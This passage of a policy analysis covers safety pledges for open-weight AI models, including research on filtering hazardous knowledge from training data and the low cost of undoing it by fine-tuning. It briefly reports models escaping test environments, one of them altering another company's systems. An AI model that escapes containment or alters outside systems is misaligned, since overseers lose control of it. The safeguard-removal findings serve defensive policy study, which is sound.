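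### Filtering at the leading companies

Anthropic published a similar study the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, science, code or prose. The company describes this as a 33% reduction, because guessing gets 25%:

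(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The effect was modest, and the model knew little about the subject to begin with. Better classifiers didn't always help. When Chen and colleagues added a second check by the classifier that had done best on artificial test documents, the model's harmful score rose slightly. They did not test whether fine-tuning would undo the filtering.

An Anthropic employee who works on misuse later explained publicly why the company hadn't relied on filtering training data to guard against chemical and biological weapons. The employee said that removing only text directly about weapons had little effect, and that removing enough to make a real difference would probably have left the model without a very broad range of useful biology and chemistry. Anthropic hasn't published the experiments behind this, so outsiders can't tell how good its filters were. Anthropic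 can also run classifiers on its own servers, an alternative that a developer lacks once it publishes a model's weights.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found the filter ineffective in their worst-case tests. It is hard to say why filtering worked in one case and not the other. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering, but none says precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result.

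### What the 2026 tests added

In January 2026, Rathi and Radford tested a finer filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, because discarding a document over a few dangerous sentences wastes the rest of it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

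The effect grew with the size of the model. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation to about 1/30. To restore the lost ability, an attacker needed 13 times as much text as for a model protected by the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as much with whole-document filtering.

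Another test, from October 2026, had less encouraging results. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines specialised models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data.

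The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged, and again the effect was larger in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost less than $80. Most of the sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't have to pay for data.

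Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*. One of the paper's 10,000-step attacks took roughly 10 hours of processor time, or about $50 at $5 an hour. They treat an attack of that length as enough to recover the lost knowledge. An attacker with suitable text could therefore remove the most durable safeguard anyone has demonstrated in an open-weight language model for less than $100.

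That condition could be important. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good text for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. They don't know how much effort a truly dangerous dataset would take. A safeguard that withstands many training steps gives little protection against someone who already has such a dataset, because a person able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

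Larger models may be harder to attack, but the evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that attackers needed a smaller share of the original training to restore a larger model, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. Computing costs also rise with size, because the cost of each training step depends roughly on how many weights are active. The $50 attack might cost about $300 on a model like Muse Spark Open, which has about six times as many active weights. Rathi and Radford also warn that very large models might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. None of these studies tested a model close to the size of Muse Spark Open, which is over a hundred times larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

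### Modules that stay behind

Filtering makes knowledge unavailable to every user of the model, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wants to serve them would have to train another model, which is very expensive. Several groups have therefore tried to confine knowledge of a subject to a removable part of one model.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM. They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. For an input x, the layer's output is

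core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from every batch of this text, but the core learns from only about half of the batches. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and now and then a random module runs too, so that the core gets used to working with or without it. Most of what is specific to virology ends up in the virology module, and the developer can delete it.

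The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In a model with 800 million weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. One training run produced all five versions, whereas filtering needed five runs. GRAM continued to match filtering closely in models of up to 5 billion weights.

The method did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data, which is closer to what a developer faces with billions of web pages. After deletion, the model still had substantial knowledge of the removed subjects. It predicted text on them as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through its training, while a model trained on filtered data did as well as one 85% of the way through.

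Other researchers are working on similar designs. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and the model lost less general knowledge than it did with earlier methods of this kind. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", the specialised parts that many large models already have.

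Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights. Switching them off would not be enough, because anyone with the file could switch them on again. The developer could then offer the full model to vetted users on its own servers, but it would have to guard the deleted modules against theft. They would still be "proprietary and unreleased" weights, which the signatories of the White House commitments promised to protect.

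GRAM has had a much easier test than *Deep Ignorance*. The attacks on it used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as those on *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

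Much of biology consists of particular findings, such as which reagent works at which temperature. Thinking Machines argues that a model learns these from specific documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning. If that is right, a developer can remove those documents without weakening the model's reasoning. The company calls this an open research question, since a capable model might still work out what the filter removed.

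Hacking depends much more on general skill. To exploit a weakness in a program, a model has to read code, notice what the programmer overlooked, write more code and try again when it fails. A programmer fixing that weakness does most of the same things. A developer could filter out hacking manuals, but filtering out programming would ruin one of the model's main uses.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports this problem with a method that marks hazardous sentences instead of deleting them. For biology, ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's harmless knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add thousands of harmless security documents, because harmless security knowledge is so similar to hazardous knowledge that the model tended to refuse harmless questions.

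GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't settle the question, because the researchers built it from research papers and measured only how well the model predicted similar text. They didn't test whether it could break into a computer. The core still learned from a large collection of ordinary code.

Models also acquire hacking skill in training that comes after developers filter the data, as GLM-5.3 did when Z.AI trained it to find vulnerabilities. Removing documents earlier wouldn't have prevented this. A developer could skip such training, but defenders want that skill too.

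Filtering also seems poorly suited to controlling behaviour such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon but not to be abusive. In some earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were easier to trick into producing it.

### Which duties a lasting safeguard could meet

Suppose a developer managed to make a model that durably lacked knowledge of biological weapons. The table shows how far this would help the developer keep each kind of promise.

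| Duty | What the safeguard would contribute | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting | Better results to report | The tests themselves, including attacks on the filtered model |
| No deployment above the threshold (Seoul IV) | Direct evidence that residual risk is low in every copy | Risks from other subjects |
| Ensuring that risk remains below the threshold (Seoul V) | Protection for as long as it outlasts new attacks | Any way to strengthen it in copies already downloaded |
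| Monitoring use | Nothing | All of it |
| Limits on who may use what | The same limit for everybody | Exceptions for vetted users, unless the developer hosts a fuller model |
| Recall and correction | Fewer occasions to need them | All control over existing copies |
| Marking images and audio | Nothing | All of it |
| Ensuring that models don't hack other systems | Very little | Almost all of it |

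Filtering training data helps most with paragraph IV. In the earlier formula for residual risk, it lowers r, the harm the model could cause without its other safeguards. Someone who removes the model's refusals still has a model that lacks knowledge of the filtered subject, at least until they train it on that subject.

Paragraph V is harder to meet, because the safeguard also has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, and the developer can't repair downloaded copies if such an attack succeeds.

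Pledges to monitor use, limit usage or recall a model commit a company to taking those actions, not just to achieving a low level of risk. A car maker that promised to recall faulty cars doesn't keep that promise by building reliable ones, even if customers are just as safe. A government might sensibly excuse a developer from monitoring for biological misuse if the model couldn't help with it. But the pledge would have to include that exemption, and the developer should say it is using the exemption rather than claim to be monitoring.

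### What a pledge would need before accepting it

A pledge that accepted durable safeguards would first have to specify how much money for computing, time and expertise the attacker has, how many attempts they can make, and which data and tools they already have. "Tamper-resistant" means little by itself, and a number of training steps isn't much better, because most readers can't tell whether 10,000 steps cost $50 or $5 million. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing in its tests of gpt-oss, while *Deep Ignorance* tested attacks with far smaller computing budgets.

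Independent testing is just as important, since outsiders have repeatedly broken safeguards that looked strong in their developers' own tests. Testers should get the weights before the public does, be free to choose their own attacks, and have private access to the filter and a sample of what it removed. They should also combine fine-tuning with prompts that supply the information missing from the training data, the attack that beat every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. No standard set of such tests exists yet, so the developer would have to state in the pledge who chooses them.

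The test budget also needs a margin for cheaper attacks developed later. For illustration, suppose the pledge is meant to stop attackers with $10,000 for five years, and the cost of a successful attack halves every year. The safeguard would have to withstand an attack costing 2⁵ × $10,000, or $320,000, on release day.

Finally, the developer would have to show results for each risk domain in its framework. A good result in biology doesn't show that a safeguard works for chemistry, let alone hacking. Within a domain, the tests should cover every language and medium the model handles, because a filter built for English text can miss a Russian manual or a labelled diagram. If no durable safeguard exists for a domain, the unprotected model has to be below that domain's threshold.

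### Should this count as compliance?

The best argument for accepting durable safeguards is that paragraph IV limits residual risk without requiring the safeguards to run on the developer's servers. If independent testers with a generous budget can't make a model useful for a biological attack, the developer has kept its promise, and it would be odd to reject the result only because the weights are public.

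Developers that keep their weights private can't be certain their safeguards will hold either. Attackers regularly get past the filters on hosted models, and a thief who steals the weights gets everything the model learned. If the training data had been filtered, the thief would have to supply the missing knowledge. Counting good safeguards toward the pledges would also give developers that publish weights a reason to build them. At present, a developer that spends heavily on filtering training data gets little more credit than one that trains its model to refuse a few requests.

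However, a developer that hosts its model can still respond when a safeguard fails, whereas a failure in an open-weight model affects every copy at once. The evidence also comes from small models and from quiz questions that only approximate real danger. If passing a particular test counts as compliance, developers may build safeguards that do little beyond passing it.

The argument for accepting durable safeguards is convincing for paragraph IV if each domain is judged separately and the developer meets the conditions above. It doesn't apply to monitoring, usage limits or recall. No published safeguard meets those conditions against an attacker with the budget that OpenAI assumed. For now, a developer can reasonably use filtering to make a biological attack harder for people with little money or expertise. Filtering doesn't yet give even that much protection against the use of a model for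 hacking. The developer should base its decision to publish the weights on what the model can do after a well-funded team has tried to restore the filtered knowledge.

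## How governments and developers have fitted pledges to open weights

Better safeguards can't yet make up for the powers a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights, so governments and developers have tried changing whom safety duties cover or what they require. In August 2026 the White House reportedly left American open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme. Later that year Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework rewritten for developers that can't control their models after release. Some critics instead want every model to meet the same risk limit, so that a developer whose model can't meet it would not publish its weights.

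### The American exemption

The programme began in June, when President Trump signed an order that lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. On 4 August, according to the same report, officials went through the detailed rules with leading AI companies. The White House had no plans to publish those rules, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so the public knows them only from people who spoke to reporters.

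Under the White House guidelines, companies would submit a model for testing only if it was American, closed and state-of-the-art at hacking, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. Open-weight models, such as Nvidia's, would be exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. Taking part is voluntary, but executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards.

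The exemption is odd because a developer that plans to publish its weights can fully meet a duty to test before release. Until then it holds every copy of the model, so it can give government testers access as easily as a developer that hosts its model can. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, before the model's Chinese developer published the weights. Early testing is also more valuable for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the model later.

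The exemption probably changes nothing in most cases, because the review covers only models with state-of-the-art hacking skills and most open-weight models are several months behind. It matters only when an open-weight model catches up with the frontier, which is when a government would most want to test the model before anyone can download it.

Xinhua reports that an exempt model might still have to undergo review if its abilities later improve sharply. Such a review would help if officials intervened before the company published the weights. But they would have to know about the improvement in time, and even a developer can be surprised, as Z.AI was by how quickly GLM-5.3 learned to hack.

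### Reasons for leaving open models out

The reported reasons are mostly about competition. Ramkumar describes the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation, and Dahlkamp and colleagues mention the fear of losing the technology race to Beijing through heavy regulation. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests the administration may want more American open-weight models after the recent attention to Chinese ones.

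Lobbying probably helped too. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign initially opposed talk among officials of restricting Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" by also winning an exemption from safety review.

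An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), makes the more principled argument that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them the same would "create paperwork without producing equal protection."

This is partly right, because a test designed for hosted models would reveal little about what an attacker could do with an open-weight one. But the government could ask for worst-case testing instead, so the difference between open and closed models doesn't justify dropping testing altogether.

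A supporter of the exemption could also argue that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. By the time an open-weight model reaches a given level of hacking skill, the government has probably tested a closed model at that level, and defenders have had some months to prepare. This argument weakens as the lag shrinks. It also depends on the two models being alike, and a test of a hosted model doesn't show how much more dangerous a different model becomes once people fine-tune it.

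### What critics object to

MacCarthy's main objection is that a company's decision to publish weights doesn't make the model safer. An outside testing company set up a hacking test wrongly, which let Muse Spark 1.1, a model Meta hosts, reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing that version from rigorous testing for that reason.

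Other critics object to the secrecy. In a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had shown the rules to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. But Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, were at the August meeting, and Fortune's sources say some smaller companies were there too.

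If an exempt model can lose its exemption by becoming too capable, its developer needs to know how capable is too capable. A developer that has seen the rules can plan its training and release date around them. Otherwise, it may not find out until the last moment whether its model is still exempt. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics have a similar worry, that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do this work in public.

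### After the September commitment

The Joint Commitment that six companies signed on 29 September doesn't appear to have ended the exemption. Its signatories promised internal controls and outside audits, whereas the exemption concerns government testing. Duball's account of the signing mentions no change to the government's testing programme.

Two weeks later, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that the administration still hadn't released the testing rules and that outsiders couldn't be sure which models they covered. The exemption therefore probably still stood when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, but only someone with access to the rules could confirm it. If it did stand, the White House wasn't asking to test Muse Spark Open before its release, although Meta had promised the White House that auditors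 would check its controls.

### A framework rewritten for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI kept the duties but changed what each one requires. They started from the general Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab had published in July. Tse and colleagues went through its six stages, from identifying risks to governing them, and marked the protocols that fail when a developer can't restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. They proposed replacements that don't need such control.

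| Approach when the developer has control | Replacement for open weights | What the developer no longer promises |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on users | Distribution platforms and companies that run the model check users and monitor use | To know its users, or to refuse any of them |
| Limits on what users can send to an API and get back | Filtered training data, safeguards meant to survive retraining, and optional filter models | To block dangerous requests in every copy |
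| Oversight of where and how people deploy the model | Evidence from abuse of similar hosted models, published derivatives and shared warnings | To notice the misuse of a particular copy |
| Rollback of a faulty release | Responses by the wider ecosystem | To replace or withdraw the model |
| Tests of the model as the developer runs it | Tests of versions modified to do the most harm | Nothing, because the new test is stricter |
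| Risk committees and review boards inside the company | The same bodies, plus separate ones at companies that modify, host or build on the model | That its own rules will govern everyone who uses the model |

The replacements that take effect before release are the most convincing, because a developer can filter its data and test a modified version of the model without relying on others, and outsiders can check the results.

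Replacements that rely on other companies are weaker. A repository or hosting company can check its users, but it hasn't promised to just because Z.AI helped write a framework that recommends it. Tse and colleagues accept that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm. They report that the European Union's code of practice settles part of this by treating a company that modifies a model as its provider once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

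Zhipu, as Z.AI was then called, had signed the Seoul commitments. On its wider reading, paragraph V of that text commits the developer to ensuring that a released model's risks remain below the thresholds. The rewritten framework promises less, but a developer can keep that promise. The developer carefully estimates the risks before release and depends on others to respond if the estimate proves wrong.

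The new framework is wider in scope than the Seoul text. It covers open-weight models that "approach or match" the frontier in a dangerous field, while the Seoul text covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Z.AI could argue that GLM-5.2 fell outside the Seoul definition, but it would have trouble arguing that the model didn't approach the frontier.

Tse and colleagues adopt Framework 2.0's danger lines for loss of control, meaning cases in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. But they leave this important risk out of their analysis of how open weights change the risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Publishing weights may not make a model misbehave more often. MacCarthy mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, as closed models have done, and nothing suggests that its open weights were the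 cause. But the same fault could do more damage in an open model, because its developer can't switch it off everywhere, as the host of a closed model can.

The document is also guidance, not a pledge. Tse and colleagues invite developers to build on it but record no promise by Z.AI to follow it. METR's list from December 2025 showed Zhipu without a safety framework, and this document alone wouldn't count as one. Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds, but the document gives no numbers for the boundaries between its zones.

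Developers may one day be able to restore some of the old protocols. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypting a model's weights so that people can run or modify the model only after an authorised decryption step. A developer could then refuse a user who had already downloaded the weights. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model, and requiring the developer's permission to run a model would remove much of what makes open weights attractive.

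### The same limit on risk for everyone

MacCarthy wants every company to be required to reduce its model's risks to an acceptable level, whether the model is open or closed. Publishing the weights would be a separate business decision that didn't change this duty. The government would ban models that failed the assessment. MacCarthy would begin by including open models in the current programme and would like Congress to make such reviews permanent and mandatory.

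Paragraph IV of the Seoul text already requires something close to this, since signatories agreed not to deploy a model whose residual risk reaches their thresholds. MacCarthy would add an independent assessor and a penalty. Toh and Jain, who propose three tiers of access, go further. They would keep the weights of the most capable systems private regardless of an individual model's test results.

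The best argument for holding open and hosted models to a common limit is that the public has the same interest in both cases. Someone whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack doesn't care whether the attacker downloaded the model or used it through a paid service. A lower standard for open models would also reward companies for giving up control. A company could train a model too dangerous to host without safeguards, publish the weights, and face less scrutiny than a competitor that kept the model on its own servers.

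One objection MacCarthy considers to including open models is that safety reviews of them are pointless because attackers can remove the safeguards, in some cases within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out.

That reply justifies building safeguards into open models, but it doesn't show that open models are as safe as hosted ones. A host can notice suspicious fine-tuning and stop it, and someone who distils a closed model has to train a new one on its answers. So if an open and a hosted model each refuse 95% of dangerous requests in a government test, the hosted model may go on refusing most of them, while a derivative of the open model might refuse none a week later. To apply the same limit fairly, the assessor would have to test the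 open model after modifying it as an attacker would.

MacCarthy also argues that a ban on open weights would be partly enforceable, despite the objection that copies spread around the world within minutes. Most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach those companies. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun laws, which don't disarm every criminal but still make the public safer. A banned model would still circulate underground, but most businesses and ordinary users wouldn't want to look for it there.

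How well the ban works depends on when it takes effect. If an American company's model fails the assessment before publication, the company doesn't upload the weights, so there is nothing to recall. Once the weights are public, a ban would have the same limits as earlier takedowns, which mostly reduced casual misuse.

Foreign developers are the hardest to regulate, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and their developers can publish them without US government approval. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow, technical dangers and requiring developers to follow American safety rules if they want to sell in the American market. MacCarthy thinks that exempting open models removes a reason for China to agree.

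### How defenders of openness reply

In July 2026, before the exemption became public, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, published a joint statement in defence of open weights (summarised in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. All four of the companies named above had accepted the Seoul commitments, so they were in effect admitting that they can't do everything the wider reading of paragraph V requires.

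They still opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need comparable models as attackers start using advanced AI, and that many independent teams can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine. They also argued that relying only on closed models would be unsafe. If a few closed models ran important services, each could become a single point of failure, and a few companies would control critical technology.

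ComplexDiscovery reported that the list of signatories later grew to 77, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. Some of these choices match the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a downloaded model, while Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps. A government should expect each company to prefer rules that suit its business, but that isn't a reason to dismiss either side's arguments.

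The concern about concentration also applies to the pledges themselves, because many of their duties describe what a company with its own servers already does. A promise to monitor accounts and ban abusers costs OpenAI little for its hosted models, because it needs accounts to bill its customers anyway. Mistral can't keep the same promise for a model that people download, however much it spends. If governments enforced such promises, they would push developers towards hosting, which the largest companies can best afford.

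This charge is strong against duties that prescribe a method but weaker against a limit on residual risk, which leaves the developer free to filter its training data, release its model in stages or publish a less capable one. A company that hosts its model would still have an advantage, because it could offer a more dangerous model behind filters. That advantage reflects its greater ability to respond when something goes wrong. Defenders of openness would have to argue that the benefits of open weights justify a higher limit. That argument is reasonable for moderate harms but much harder to defend for a biological attack.

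Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, rejects prohibition for a different reason. If the United States stopped producing open-weight models, Chinese ones would spread anyway, because open-weight models are often cheaper and businesses like to adapt them and keep their data private. Hedlin wants the government to commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to American open-weight models and pay only when a model meets set criteria for performance and safety. Federal agencies would also favour secure American open models where these suit their work, and closed developers could sell other American companies the right to train open models on the outputs of closed ones.

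Hedlin and MacCarthy both want safety standards for open models and an agreement with China. MacCarthy would get the agreement by controlling access to the American market. Hedlin thinks the United States first needs its own frontier open-weight models, since China could otherwise see a proposed standard as an excuse to weaken China's AI industry. Hedlin also expects open weights to need different rules, because users can change the model and the developer can't recall it. Governments could still set a common limit on risk if they let developers who release open weights meet it in their own way.

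### Grading a clause that a company can't perform

Anyone who grades companies on their pledges has to decide how to treat duties that a developer can't perform after publishing its weights. Suppose a pledge has ten clauses. A developer that hosts its model keeps eight and neglects two. A developer that publishes its weights keeps six and can't keep the other four, because they require control over downloaded copies.

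| How the grader treats those four clauses | Host's score | Open releaser's score |
|---|---|---|
| As broken promises | 80% | 60% |
| As half kept, because the developer uses substitutes | 80% | 80% |
| As inapplicable, and leaves them out | 80% | 100% |

Which company scores higher depends on how the grader treats clauses that a company can no longer keep after publishing the weights. Counting them as broken is fair if the company signed them without reservation, because it knew what publishing the weights would mean. Leaving them out better reflects how hard the company tried, but a company could then raise its score by giving up more control, since each power it lost would remove another difficult clause from the test. A grader can avoid both problems by reporting how many promises each company kept, how many it neglected, and how many it gave up the power to keep.

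*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments of 2023, using what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

Publishing weights doesn't excuse a zero on the weight-security commitment, because even a company that publishes all its models has to guard each one until it is uploaded. The grades depend on what companies disclose, so a zero may mean that a company protected its weights but didn't say so publicly. Of the eight commitments, only marking audio and images becomes hard to keep once a model has been downloaded, so open release can explain only a small part of a company's low score.

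The 2026 assessment by Paskov and colleagues uses four criteria, all about how developers evaluate open-weight models. Developers can do this work before release, while they still hold every copy of the weights. Most of the model families met none of the criteria, even though publishing the weights doesn't prevent developers from meeting them.
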